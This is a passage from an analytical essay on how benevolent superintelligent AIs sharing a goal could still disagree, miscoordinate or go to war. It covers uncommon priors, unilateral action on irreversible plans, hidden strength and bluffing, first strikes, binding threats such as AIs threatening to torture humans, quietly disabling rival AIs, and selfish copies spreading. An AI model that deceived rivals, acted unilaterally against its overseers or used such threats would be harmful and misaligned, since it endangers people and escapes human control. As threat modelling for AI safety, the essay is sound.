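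Superintelligences would presumably make fewer errors, but separately built ones could easily start with different assumptions. Developers choose an AI's architecture and training data, and usually set its initial parameters at random. These choices affect how the AI extends what it has learned to new cases, such as a method that nobody has tried. A more principled design would give higher prior probability to hypotheses that shorter computer programs can express. But as Aaronson points out, a program's length depends on the programming language, so teams that picked different languages would build AIs with different priors. Plenty of data would outweigh the difference, but there may be very little data on a single unprecedented method.

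Aaronson concludes that the common prior assumption is "fundamentally misguided" as a way of understanding disagreement. He writes that five-year-olds at Sunday school are to some extent getting their priors there, rather than updating a shared prior over possible religions on what the teacher tells them. An AI could be said to get its priors from training in the same way. But AIs that learned from much the same human writing might have similar priors, which would help them agree. Nayebi measures how far the agents' beliefs would have to move for them to share a prior, and for a broad class of protocols, his lower bound on the amount of communication needed to reach agreement rises with this distance.

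Robin Hanson argues in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (2006) that different priors are hard to defend once agents think about where those priors came from. He says an agent should believe that its prior would have been different only in situations where the relevant chances were different too. Suppose A learns that it is optimistic about irreversible methods only because of a random number drawn at the start of its training, and that B is pessimistic because of another. A cannot meet Hanson's condition, because the random number has nothing to do with whether the methods work. Hanson shows that Bayesians who meet the condition, and who agree enough about the origins of their priors, must have the same priors.

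Aaronson replies that you can calculate what you would expect with someone else's prior without having any reason to adopt that prior. There is also a practical difficulty if A decides that its optimism is arbitrary, because its sense of what would be a reasonable replacement comes from the same training that produced the optimism.

A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Re-understanding Robin Hanson's "Pre-Rationality"* suggested a way around this for two AIs in symmetrical positions. If each can infer that the other will mirror whatever it does, it can bring about a similar move by shifting its own beliefs towards the other's. Both might be better off by the standards of their original priors. But an AI that changes its beliefs for this reason is compromising without learning anything about whether the method works.

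The 2017 LessWrong thread contains a more radical suggestion, which its proponent called "probability as caring". Before a coin toss, I can say that everything good in life will be worth nine times as much to me if the coin lands heads. This affects every decision I make in the same way as raising my credence in heads from 50% to 90%. Similarly, B could say that A shares B's credence of 0.4 in the irreversible method, but cares six times as much about welfare in worlds where the method works. The weights on the two kinds of world are then 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 and 0.6, so the irreversible method scores 24 and the safe one 18. That is the same ratio as 8 to 6, and no choice A makes could show which description is right.

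The commenter meant this as good news, because once the priors match, the AIs have only a difference in values to bargain over. This also bears on whether they could merge their goals. But it weakens the hope that a shared goal will keep the peace. If A and B have different priors, they can behave exactly like AIs with different values, even if their developers gave them the same utility function.

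Others in the thread objected that the trick works only for decisions, not forecasts, and that the rescaling might get very messy in complicated cases. Hanson's blog post *Rationality Requires Common Priors* similarly argues that calling an event unlikely is different from caring less about what happens if it occurs, so we can't freely substitute one for the other. People can be wrong about how likely something is. However B describes A's preferences, A will still change its mind about the method if it sees the method fail.

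### When a trial can settle it

Suppose a trial could show for certain whether the irreversible method works, and A and B would then use it if it works and the safe method if it doesn't. A expects 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 9.2 from this, and B expects 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.6. Without a trial, A expects 8 even if it gets its own way, and B expects 6 if it gets its own. So both would prefer a trial with no downside to outright victory.

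Delay can change this if people suffer while the trial runs. If the loss is 1.4 points, A expects 7.8 from the trial and would rather use its own method at once, while B expects 6.2 and still wants the trial. They now disagree about whether to investigate, although A would still prefer the trial to giving in. If the loss exceeds 1.6 points, each would rather use its own method at once.

When there is a deadline, waiting can also amount to deciding not to act. If the irreversible method can work only before a plague has spread, B wins the argument by asking for more tests until it is too late. A might suspect B of stalling even if B's doubts are sincere.

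Most trials are inconclusive, but their results can still change an AI's choice. B would switch to A's side after a result more than 2.25 times as likely if the method works as if it fails, because its credence would then exceed 0.6. A would switch to B's side after a result about 2.7 times as likely if the method fails as if it works. But the AIs may also disagree about how to read the result. A might think that a successful trial on a thousand volunteers is strong evidence about everyone else. B might think that the real danger would appear only when no unaltered people were left to notice a mistake, so only the irreversible act itself would be a conclusive trial.

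Agents with different priors will usually converge in their beliefs if they share enough evidence and neither rules out anything the other thinks possible. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem to this effect in 1962. Collina and colleagues also do without a common prior, but they require the agents to be calibrated, so that events an agent gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. This works well when agents make many similar predictions and see how each one turns out. But an AI with an excellent record on vaccines and school reforms may have no record on permanent changes to the human brain, and after the first such change there may be no others to predict.

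The AIs may also struggle to test a method that changes the people who judge it. Suppose they agree that it works only if people end up satisfied with their lives in a way that would survive full information. They alter the brains of some volunteers and ask them how they feel. If the method worked, 99% would say they were delighted. If it failed, and merely left them unable to see what they had lost, perhaps 95% would say the same. One volunteer's report of delight would therefore raise B's credence that the method works only from 0.40 to 0.41, and A's from 0.80 to 0.81. The AIs could learn more by examining the brains directly, as long as they agreed about which brain states amount to real satisfaction. That would be easiest if they were hedonists who already knew what pleasure looks like in the brain.

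### When the most optimistic AI decides

If the AIs can't settle their disagreement, the outcome may depend on which of them can act without the other. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, study agents who all want only the common good and can each carry out a plan alone. Each agent estimates the plan's value with random error and acts if its estimate is positive, so the plan goes ahead whenever the most optimistic agent approves of it. If each agent independently has a probability p of wrongly approving a bad plan, the probability that at least one of N agents does so is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

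Bostrom and colleagues give an example in which a plan is bad by exactly one standard deviation of the error in each agent's estimate of its value. A single agent would go ahead 16% of the time. The chance that at least one agent goes ahead is 29% with two agents and about half with four, even though none of them is selfish or biased. Bostrom and colleagues also cite the real case of Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier who had a dozen or two European rabbits brought to Australia in 1859. Many others could have done the same and had not, and the rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

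The unilateralist's curse can also work in reverse. If any one agent can spoil a plan, the most pessimistic agent decides whether it goes ahead, so good plans fail too often. Even when agents can undo each other's actions, they may end up in what Bostrom and colleagues call a "costly tug-o-war". Irreversible actions make the conflict worse, because an agent that objects to one can only stop it beforehand.

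"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" gives reasons for caution about Aumann's theorem as a cure, mainly because the theorem assumes a common prior, but it points out that sufficiently rational agents can avoid the curse without communicating. Each agent should ask what the plan is probably worth given that everyone else has decided against it, because its own decision matters only in that case. If the values of plans and the errors both follow standard bell curves, a member of a pair should act only when its estimate is above 0.54, and a member of a group of four only when it is above 1. For A, an equally clever AI's refusal to use the irreversible method, despite having the same goal, is evidence against the method. But this reasoning assumes that the AIs share a prior and differ only in their data. If A thinks B's prior is too pessimistic, A will give B's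 refusal little weight.

The AIs could instead agree on who decides. Bostrom and colleagues show that even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest agent choose, removes the group's bias, and in their simulations it comes close to the more complicated Bayesian method. A majority vote does better still, but two AIs that disagree have no majority. Under a rule like this, an agent can still think the decision is wrong as long as it doesn't act on that belief, which they summarize as "comply in action, defy in thought." An AI that cared only about human happiness might find it hard to comply if it thought the decision would lower the world's happiness by 2 points.

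### Agreeing about everything and still colliding

Two AIs with the same goal and the same beliefs can still fail through bad coordination. Suppose a plague is spreading, and there are two vaccines, either of which would end it. A second dose of the same vaccine is harmless, but anyone who gets both vaccines has no protection at all. Each AI is about to vaccinate everyone. Their utilities are identical, so one number in each cell is enough:

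| | B uses vaccine 1 | B uses vaccine 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses vaccine 1** | 10 | 0 |
| **A uses vaccine 2** | 0 | 10 |

This is a common-interest game, because both AIs rank the outcomes in the same order. It has two equilibria in which the vaccines work, one where both AIs use vaccine 1 and one where both use vaccine 2. In either case, neither AI would want to change its choice alone. In a third equilibrium, each AI chooses at random and they match half the time. An AI can't tell from the table which vaccine the other will pick.

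In *Sufficient Conditions for Cooperation Between Rational Agents*, DiGiovanni and Clifton list pure coordination failure among the reasons rational agents fail to cooperate. Both agents want the same outcome, but their beliefs about each other lead them to play their parts in different equilibria. One of their examples is the economist Thomas Schelling's puzzle about two people who have to meet in New York without having agreed on a place. Many of the people Schelling asked chose Grand Central Station because they thought others would think of it too. AIs that learned from similar data might find similar choices obvious, but if two AIs have very different designs, the obvious choice for one might not occur to the other.

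If the AIs can try again after a mismatch and each chooses at random, the chance that they are still mismatched after ten attempts is about one in a thousand. But if the vaccine can be given only once, they have a 50% chance of wasting it. Deferring to each other may not help, since two identical AIs that notice the mismatch could both switch to the other's vaccine and be mismatched again. They would need something to tell them apart, such as a serial number, or else a random choice. Early Ethernet networks used random waiting times to keep two computers whose messages had collided from resending them at the same moment.

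A single message normally solves the problem. If A announces that it will use vaccine 1, it has no reason to lie, and B has no reason to use a different one. This makes pure coordination much easier than the dispute over the irreversible method, where an announcement from A would give B a reason to stop A.

Slow messages can leave a gap in what the AIs know about each other. A radio signal takes between about 3 and 22 minutes to travel from Earth to Mars, which is a long time for an AI that makes decisions in milliseconds. A better-known problem is that messages can be lost. If AI A announces a plan to AI B and any message might go astray, A cannot be sure that B got the announcement, B cannot be sure that A got the reply, and no number of further confirmations makes the plan common knowledge. In practice, the AIs could tolerate this uncertainty because they can send the same message several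 times. If 1% of messages are lost independently, the chance of losing all five copies of an announcement is one in ten billion.

Distrust is harder to prevent by design. Suppose B thinks that A may be an impostor that wants the vaccines to fail and would announce vaccine 1 but use vaccine 2. If B has to choose one of the vaccines, it should follow the announcement if its credence that A is sincere is above 0.5. But if B could instead seal off part of the world and protect the people in it, for a guaranteed welfare of 6, it should follow A only if that credence is above 0.6. Moderate suspicion could therefore keep two sincere AIs from cooperating, and A might well see B's closed border as a hostile act.

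This is not yet war, because neither AI has tried to disable or change the other. But B may not know why its vaccine is failing, and if it concludes that A sabotaged the programme, it has a reason to disable A. The AIs might also agree that one of them should direct the response to the plague, without caring which, and yet both take command and start overriding each other's systems. Since either would be willing to step aside, a single trusted message should end that kind of war quickly, unless the first attack has destroyed their means of communicating.

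In larger groups, competition can stop members from achieving a goal they all share. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition among companies and armies will favour AIs that deceive others and gain power, because selfish variants tend to have an advantage over altruistic ones. This can happen even if no company or army wants it, as long as each fears falling behind the others.

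Benevolent AIs could be vulnerable to the same process if they copied themselves in large numbers with small variations. Suppose 99% of them use all their resources for human welfare, while 1% use a little to make extra copies of themselves and so multiply 10% faster per generation than the others. After 49 generations these AIs are the majority, even though all the AIs began with practically the same goal and none decided to give it up.

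The process needs a population, copying errors and rivals who let it happen, so it is much less of a threat to two superintelligences than to a million. Two AIs that cared about human happiness could foresee it and would have good reason to prevent it, for example by checking each copy against the original and deleting any that differed. But once a variant has spread, deleting it means attacking AIs that may still believe they are working for human happiness.

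## Why a dispute could end in war and not a bargain

War destroys things that the two sides could have shared, so there should be some settlement that both prefer to fighting. The central puzzle about war, according to Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), is why the two sides fight anyway. Fearon argues that an explanation of a war has to show what kept them from making a deal beforehand, as well as what each side hoped to gain. He wrote about states, but the puzzle is the same for two AIs that both want people to be happy.

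A is the AI that preserves people's choices, and B is the AI that alters their brains. They have to settle what share of humanity will live under A's method, with everyone else living under B's. On each AI's scale, 1 means that everyone lives under its own method. Suppose A would win a war with probability p, the winner would decide how everyone lives, and fighting would lower the outcome by a on A's scale and by b on B's. A expects p − a from war, so it prefers any larger share to fighting. B expects 1 − p − b, so it prefers any deal that gives A less than p + b. Any share between p − a and p + b is therefore better for both AIs than war. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range.

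If A has a 60% chance of winning and the damage from war would be as bad for each side as losing a 10% share of humanity, both sides would prefer any deal that gives A between 50% and 70% of humanity. A would rather take 55% than fight, for example, and B would rather take the other 45%. The range of acceptable deals is as wide as the damage to both sides added together, so some deal exists whenever war does any damage. A weaker AI would get a worse deal than a strong one, but still a better one than it could expect from fighting.

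### When each AI sees some good in the other's method

In this model, neither side benefits from what the other holds, and each counts only its own losses. Benevolent AIs could differ on both points. If the war does 0.1 of damage to the people on each side, and each AI counts all human losses as its own, each AI loses 0.2. The range then widens to between 0.4 and 0.8.

An AI may also see some value in its rival's method. Let s be the worth of the rival's method to an AI whose own method is worth 1. If A has a share x of humanity, its utility is x + s(1 − x). War gives it p + s(1 − p) − a, so A prefers peace if x is greater than p − a/(1 − s). Similarly, B's upper limit on x is p + b/(1 − s). Seeing value in the rival's method therefore has the same effect as dividing the cost of war by 1 − s. Fearon makes the underlying point about states. His cost terms also reflect how much a side stands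 to gain, so they are large when winning would bring little benefit.

With a 60% chance for A and costs of 0.1 each, the ranges are:

| Worth of the rival's method (s) | Cost divided by 1 − s | Shares for A that both prefer to war |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | Any share at all |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 to 0.8 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 to 0.7 |
| −1 | 0.05 | 0.55 to 0.65 |

In the top row, each AI would rather let the other have everyone than fight. In the bottom row, each AI thinks the other's paradise is as bad as its own is good, and the bargaining range is half as wide as it would be between two indifferent states.

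Disputes over which method works tend to belong near the top of the table. In the dispute about the irreversible method, one AI expected 8 from its own choice and 6 from its rival's, which makes its s about 0.75. The other expected 6 and 4, which makes its s about 0.67. Disputes over what happiness is can fall anywhere in the table. An AI that wants people to be satisfied with their lives might think a world of mild pleasure was nearly as good, but a Kantian AI might think a world of contented people with altered brains was worse than an empty one. An AI that insists on being the one that makes people happy has an s of 0 even when its rival shares its idea of happiness.

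The bargaining range never closes, however low s falls, so disagreement about happiness alone cannot cause a war between two AIs that meet the model's assumptions. But the disagreement narrows the range, so a smaller mistake or a weaker temptation can cause a war. Clifton and colleagues sort the possible causes into private information, the inability to make binding commitments, and miscoordination. They also discuss preferences by which a party sees little harm in conflict.

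### Hiding strength and exaggerating resolve

Suppose A thinks it has a 75% chance of winning, while B thinks its own chance is 60%. If war would mean a loss of 0.1 for each, A will accept no less than 65% of humanity and B will let it have no more than 50%, so no deal satisfies both. In general, a deal is possible only if the two estimates add up to less than 1 + a + b, where a and b are the losses A and B expect from war. Here the estimates add up to 1.35, and the limit is 1.2. If each AI saw half as much value in the other's method as in its own, the limit would be 1.4 and a deal would be possible.

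Superintelligences might find it hard to estimate their odds of winning a war. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* gives several reasons why AIs and humans might disagree about who would win, and some of them also apply to two AIs. Nobody knows how to turn test scores into a chance of victory, there are no earlier wars of this kind to learn from, and the fighting might be over information and networks instead of territory. Goldstein admits that both sides might face the same difficulty and still agree on the odds.

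A and B could also pool their evidence about each other's strength, as two AIs with the same goal would pool evidence when they disagreed about a medical method, but evidence about strength affects who gets what. Each AI has a reason to look stronger than it is, because this gets it a better deal, and to hide what it would do in a war. Fearon gives the example of Japan and Russia in 1904. The Russians were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and a good plan, but the Russians would not have believed Japan if it had simply said so, and explaining the plan might have ruined it.

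Two AIs can agree about the odds and still fight because one doesn't know how much the other minds losing. Suppose A sees no value in B's method, and makes a demand that B must accept or fight. If B thinks A's method is worthless, it will fight any demand above 0.7. If B thinks A's method is two-thirds as good as its own, it will accept any demand up to 0.9. Only B knows which is true. A can safely demand 0.7, or it can demand 0.9 and risk a war that is worth 0.5 to it. If A thinks there is an 80% chance that B sees some good in its method, demanding 0.9 is worth 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82, more than the safe 0.7. A therefore demands 0.9 and accepts a 20% risk of war.

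If B tells A that it finds A's method worthless, A has no reason to believe it, because B would get a better deal by saying so whether or not it was true. Fearon proves that in a model like this one, announcements that don't themselves change either side's payoffs leave both A's demand and the risk of war unchanged, as long as A doesn't pick its demand at random. In July 1914, Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, but the German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". A benevolent AI that sincerely thought its rival's plan was a catastrophe could be in Russia's position, because an AI that only mildly disliked the plan would have reason to say the same.

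An AI can make a warning believable by doing something that a less determined AI would be unwilling to do, such as putting its systems on a war footing. Fearon points out that signals like this work partly because they create a real danger of war. Disclosing resolve directly would be safer if the AIs could verify what was disclosed. The AI with the most resolve would gain by revealing it. Silence would then suggest weakness, so the AI with the next most resolve would reveal its own, and so on. Clifton and colleagues warn that this process can fail if revealing an AI's strength also reveals how to defeat it. The AI would then want a binding promise from its rival not to exploit what it learned.

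### Deals that would not hold

The bargaining range depends on the AIs being willing to settle for a share. Suppose instead that each thinks half a world is much less than half as good as a whole one, perhaps because A thinks that nobody is really free while B is altering their neighbours. If each AI's utility is the square of its share, A will accept no less than 71% and B will let it have no more than 45%, so no split satisfies both. They could hold a lottery that gives A a 60% chance of getting everyone. Both would prefer this to war, since the lottery is worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, while war is worth 0.5 and 0.3.

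After the draw, however, the loser has nothing and could still fight. In a similar example from Clifton and colleagues, two countries draw lots for a holy site, and the loser has no reason to concede unless it has bound itself to honour the result. Powell (2006) concludes that indivisible stakes should be seen as a commitment problem, not a separate cause of war. Fearon also doubts that stakes are often indivisible, since the parties can usually offer something else in exchange. A and B could trade planets, computing power or influence over people not yet born.

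First strikes create another commitment problem. Suppose A would win with a probability of 0.75 if it attacked first and 0.45 if B did. A would leave B alone only if A's share was at least 0.75 − 0.1 = 0.65, and B would leave A alone only if A's share was at most 0.45 + 0.1 = 0.55. Both would still prefer a 60–40 split to a war, but at that split each gains by attacking first. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than have a shoot-out, but would each shoot the other in the back if they could. Neither can deter the other by threatening to retaliate, because the victim would be dead.

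Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages have often been large enough to rule out peace between states. Even in July 1914, leaders did not think that one side was bound to attack no matter what they agreed. AIs might face a stronger temptation to strike first, because software can act in milliseconds and a successful attack could leave the victim unable to respond. Counting all human losses would raise each AI's expected loss from war. If that loss rises to 0.2, A needs only 0.55 and B will allow up to 0.65, so peace is possible again.

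A shift in power can also cause a war, even if both AIs agree about everything and neither gains by striking first. Suppose B is about to finish an upgrade that will permanently cut A's chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.3. Each AI gives every period 95% of the weight of the one before. If having everyone live under A's method for one period is worth 1 to A, having them live under it forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. Each side would lose a tenth of that, or 2, by fighting a war.

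- If A attacks now, it can expect 0.6 × 20 − 2 = 10.
- If it waits, the most B can offer in the first period is everyone, which is worth 1. After the upgrade, B could expect 0.7 × 20 − 2 = 12 from a war, which is 60% of 20, so it will never leave A more than 40%. That is worth 0.95 × 0.4 × 20 = 7.6 to A. The best peace A can hope for is therefore worth 8.6.

So A attacks, and war gives A 10 and B 6. If B could bind itself to leave A 60% forever, A would get 12 and B would get 8. B would be willing to promise this, but once it had the upgrade, it would do better by breaking the promise. A attacks because it fears the peace it would then have to accept, in which B would alter most of humanity, and not because it expects B to attack later. Fearon gives the same explanation for why declining states attack.

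If both AIs count all the human losses, each loses 4 by fighting. War is then worth 8 to A, and the best peace is worth 10.5, because B would now let A have up to half. Peace is therefore possible, but A would need at least 37% after the upgrade, when B could hold it to 10%, so A would still have to trust B to be generous.

States have sometimes dealt with shifts in power by sharing their gains. In the European diplomacy Fearon describes, a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals make gains too. B could do something similar by delaying its upgrade or giving A a copy. A copy would be much easier to hand over than a province or a railway network, though B would have to be sure it worked equally well for A. Sudden jumps in ability would be harder to manage than steady growth. Goldstein cites Fearon's 1996 argument that rational agents may be able to handle gradual shifts by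 bargaining, and notes that AIs may gain abilities abruptly or improve themselves at an increasing rate.

A deal can also be unsafe because the deal itself shifts power. In 1939, Finland refused to give Stalin a few tiny islands he wanted for the defence of Leningrad, partly because it expected him to use them to press for more. Two AIs dividing up the world's data centres would face the same difficulty, because each data centre an AI gained would strengthen it in the next negotiation.

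### Commitments that collide

Binding commitments solve these problems but create another, because an AI can commit itself to a demand before it knows what its rival has done. If A has committed to accepting no less than 65% of humanity and B to keeping at least 45%, they will fight, even though each would have accepted the other's demand if it had not already committed to its own.

Here are the AIs' expected utilities, with costs of 0.1 and a 60% chance of victory for A:

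| | B commits to keeping 45% | B stays flexible |
|---|---|---|
| **A commits to 65%** | War: 0.50 for A, 0.30 for B | 0.65 for A, 0.35 for B |
| **A stays flexible** | 0.55 for A, 0.45 for B | 0.60 for A, 0.40 for B |

An AI gains 0.05 by committing if the other stays flexible, and loses 0.05 if the other has also committed. It should therefore commit whenever it thinks the other is more likely to be flexible than committed. If each thinks there is a 40% chance that the other has committed, both will commit and war will follow for certain, even though neither has miscalculated or lied.

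Turchin and Denkenberger describe an extreme version in which several AIs build doomsday weapons and set them to go off under conditions that cannot all be avoided. They compare it to a game of chicken in which both drivers throw their steering wheels out of the window. They also imagine two friendly AIs that each threaten to torture humans unless the other shuts down, which would turn human suffering into "a currency between two AIs" that both claim to value human life. An AI that sincerely valued human life would hate to carry out such a threat, so its rival should doubt it, but an AI that had already bound itself would have to carry it out.

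Clifton and colleagues suggest some precautions. AIs could make commitments with a fallback, so that if their demands clash they bargain a second time, and a third if necessary. Designers could also give an AI a surrogate goal, so that it reacts to a threat to do something harmless, such as simulating clouds, in the same way as to a threat against what it really cares about. If A had such a goal, B could put pressure on it by threatening to simulate clouds, and nobody would suffer if B carried out the threat.

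AIs may also commit to different demands because they disagree about what is fair. In the original example, an equal split gives A half of humanity, which is what it expects from a war, so B would get the entire benefit of peace. Sharing the benefit of peace equally gives A 60%. Both rules are impartial, but an AI designed to follow one could see the other as an attempt to cheat.

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) tested what happens when separately trained AIs disagree in this way. In its simplest game, two players each choose one of two options. If both choose the first, one player gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both choose the second, they get 2 each. If their choices differ, they get nothing. Three respectable standards of fairness favour different outcomes here. The first option has the highest total, the second is best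 for whoever is worst off, and tossing a coin to decide which option both choose gives the highest product of the players' expected gains (3 × 1.5).

They also used a more complicated game in which two players move around a grid collecting coins. The players can pick up some coins only by moving onto them together, and one player benefits more from these than the other. Each player can also collect some coins alone. Always working together gives the highest combined payoff, but a player that cares about equality will think the player who benefits less should sometimes take a coin for itself. The learning algorithm punished behaviour that it classified as cheating.

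The scores below range from 0 (a complete failure to cooperate) to 1 (the best result by one of the two standards). A flexible player could switch standards when it noticed that the other player was following a different one.

| | Second player maximises the total | Second player dislikes inequality | Second player is flexible |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First player maximises the total** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
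| **First player dislikes inequality** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **First player is flexible** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The same two standards produced a score of 0.12 or 0.92, depending on which player followed which. This is probably because they clash only when the less fortunate player expects compensation and the more fortunate one treats this as cheating. If the more fortunate player instead cares about equality, neither has anything to punish.

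Making one player flexible raised the result from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91. But Stastny and colleagues point out that flexible players can be exploited. A flexible player that meets one with a fixed dislike of inequality ends up following the other's standard, which gives designers a reason to make their own AI inflexible. The agents in these experiments were simple programs that could not communicate with each other, so their failures are weak evidence about superintelligences. But the experiments do show that two systems can punish each other for pursuing their goals even when both goals are impartial.

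### When war looks cheap

Some preferences make an AI less reluctant to fight. Clifton and colleagues mention spite, a willingness to take risks, and an unforgiving attitude that leads an agent to punish its rival indefinitely rather than accept a settlement it dislikes. They think any agent would probably see some downside to conflict. But milder forms of these preferences also shrink the bargaining range, and training could produce them by accident. For example, if developers reward an AI for outscoring its opponents, it may learn to give up some of its own score to lower theirs.

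A benevolent AI could behave spitefully without wishing anyone harm. If it believes that B's altered people are worse off than dead, it counts every extra person B looks after as a loss (s = −1). An AI that believes violations of autonomy deserve punishment could be similarly unforgiving.

Caring about future people could also make the losses from war seem small. Suppose an AI expects 10^15 people to live if humanity survives and spreads, and weights them all equally. On a scale where the whole future is worth 1, it would count a war that killed 10 billion people as a loss of only 0.00001. If both AIs thought this way and saw no value in each other's methods, the bargaining range would be 0.002 percentage points wide. Overconfidence of one percentage point about the odds of winning could then rule out a deal. An AI that gave more weight to people who already exist would be much more cautious.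 Both kinds of AI would expect a large loss from a war that might cause extinction, since it would put the whole future at risk.

The fighting might be very small. In *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, Turchin and Denkenberger imagine an AI using clouds of tiny robots to disarm a country's nuclear weapons. This would look peaceful from outside, but the country would see it as an act of war. One AI could also disable another by corrupting a file or cutting off its power, and people might notice only that a service had stopped working.

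A quiet war would be better for people than a loud one, but AIs would have less reason to avoid it. If each side's loss from fighting falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the range of bargains that both prefer to war shrinks from 0.5–0.7 to 0.59–0.61. Disabling a rival in one move also works best as a surprise, and when the range is this narrow, even a small advantage from striking first could rule out a stable peace. The war might not stay quiet, because if the first attempt failed, the damaged AI could respond with whatever it had left.

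### Suspecting a sincere rival

All these examples assume that each AI knows what the other wants. Turchin and Denkenberger also consider the kind of suspicion that started the arms race in the 2017 story. They think all the friendly AIs would have to arm if even one of them doubted another's goals. The AIs might then keep an uneasy truce while each prepared for a war that none of them had planned.

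Suppose that B's method would be worth 0.9 to A if B is sincere, and nothing if B is secretly a paperclip maximiser. The smallest share of humanity that A would accept instead of fighting depends on its credence that B is sincere:

| A's credence that B is sincere | Smallest share A would accept |
|---|---|
| 100% | None at all |
| 90% | 7% |
| 50% | 42% |
| 0% | 50% |

Suspicion removes the protection that comes from having similar goals, but even if A were sure that B was an impostor, it would prefer a good enough deal to a war. The greater danger is that suspicion makes the other causes of war worse. If A trusted B, it would hardly mind B becoming stronger, but a suspicious A has to consider that an impostor would behave perfectly until it had finished its upgrade. If A then strengthens its defences as a precaution, B may conclude that A is the impostor.

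Turchin and Denkenberger warn that an accidental war resulting from an arms race like this could be far more destructive than a nuclear war between human states. People could be targets as well as bystanders. Nuclear strategists call an attack on what the enemy values, such as its cities, a "counter-value" attack, and a benevolent AI values people. An AI that made such an attack would kill the people it was supposed to make happy, so it would have to believe that the alternative was worse for them.

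### Would rational agents ever fight?

Vladimir Slepnev, who writes on LessWrong as cousin_it, argued in the 2017 thread under *Self-modification as a game theory problem* that sufficiently rational agents would never go to war. He wrote that war wastes resources and happens only because the two sides disagree about who would win, so at least one of them must be wrong. Rational agents would work out the odds together and divide the resources in the same proportion. With a 60% chance of winning, A would get 60% of humanity, which is in the middle of the bargaining range.

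Another commenter replied with Fearon's two explanations, private information and commitment problems. Fearon's model of shifting power shows that Slepnev's claim about the cause of war is too narrow. In the example of B's upgrade, both AIs know that A's chance of winning is 0.6 now and will be 0.3 later, and A still attacks. Agreeing about the odds is not enough to prevent war if the stronger side can demand a new division every time the odds change.

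Slepnev suggested that the AIs could replace the war with a simulation, or fight in 1% of the universe, and bind themselves to accept the result. If A had a secret advantage, B could promise A a larger share, provided an agreed procedure confirmed the advantage. The others objected that just knowing a secret advantage exists might help B counter it, and that the advantage might be a way of cheating on commitments. A weaker AI might also drag out the negotiations while it gained strength. And if the AIs know too little about each other to avoid a war, they may also know too little to agree on a procedure for sharing information.

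They also discussed whether bargaining would reward an AI for becoming dangerous. If A will make concessions to B to avoid a destructive war, B has a reason to build weapons that would make the war more destructive. Slepnev replied that B wouldn't need to build them, because the AIs could take B's ability to build them into account when they made their deal. That works if the AIs make the deal before either builds the weapons and they agree about what each could have built. Slepnev accepted that bargaining between AIs was a very hard problem and said that almost nothing was known about it.

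He also explained that his standard for "sufficiently rational" was high and included the ability to make binding commitments. Much of his claim follows from that definition. An AI that can bind itself and prove it has done so does not face the problem of B's upgrade. But a superintelligence could be brilliant at science and strategy and still be unable to convince a rival that it won't change its mind.

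Clifton and colleagues partly support Slepnev. They report that agents who can disclose information conditionally and commit to deals always have an efficient equilibrium available, meaning one with no alternative that both would prefer. They doubt that AIs would have these abilities from the start. Early AIs might be able to start a destructive war before they could redesign themselves to be more trustworthy, and an AI that stopped to make itself easier to inspect might fall behind its rivals. Some limits may also remain however intelligent the AIs are. If an AI's willingness to fight depends on a vast number of details, its rivals may be able to learn it only by running a resource-intensive simulation of that AI.

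Even AIs with a perfect ability to make commitments and disclose information could go to war if each had already committed to a different deal. Clifton and colleagues add that improving these abilities could make things worse before making them better, because an AI has more reason to make threats when it is better at making them believable.

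## Whether AIs could merge their goals

In the example of B's upgrade, both AIs would have preferred a permanent 60–40 division of humanity to war, but B would have broken its promise once it was stronger. If the two AIs replaced themselves with one AI that served both their goals, no separate B would be left to gain from breaking the promise. The upgrade would make the joint AI stronger, so A would have no reason to fear the upgrade. Each AI would still need a way to check that the other had gone through with the merger.

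### The values handshake

On LessWrong this idea is called a "values handshake", a name that comes from the blogger Scott Alexander's essay *The Hour I First Believed* (2018). Alexander imagines that humans build an AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips, and that aliens in the Andromeda galaxy build one that wants thumbtacks. If the two AIs fought when they met, the loser might be wiped out, the winner might end up too weak to resist a third party, and a losing superintelligence might do something drastic, such as destroying the universe. If both know that the paperclip AI has a 60% chance of winning, they could instead rewrite themselves as a single AI that makes paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix.

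Alexander thinks merging goals is better than giving each AI part of the universe. The joint AI could put every resource to its best use without trading, and outsiders could not set its two halves against each other. He assumes that the AIs trust each other and agree on the odds.

Real AIs may not be able to merge their goals. Today's systems are neural networks, and engineers can't simply extract a utility function from one network and average it with another's. Two such AIs could still design a successor together, but they would have to agree on what it should value and specify that precisely enough to build it.

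A 60–40 mix also requires choosing a formula, and weights of 0.6 and 0.4 don't necessarily produce that mix. Suppose the joint AI maximises 0.6 × (number of paperclips) + 0.4 × (number of thumbtacks). If a ton of steel makes as many paperclips as thumbtacks, the AI will make only paperclips from it, because each one adds more to the total. It will make thumbtacks only from materials that yield more than 1.5 times as many thumbtacks as paperclips.

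### Adding up two utility functions

The standard argument for a weighted sum comes from Harsanyi, the economist who thought that rational people with the same information should have the same credences. His aggregation theorem, published in 1955, has four conditions. For two AIs they are:

- Each AI maximises expected utility.
- The merged AI also maximises expected utility.
- All of them use the same probabilities.
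- If both AIs are indifferent between two plans, so is the merged AI. If one AI prefers a plan and the other likes it at least as much as the alternative, the merged AI prefers it too.

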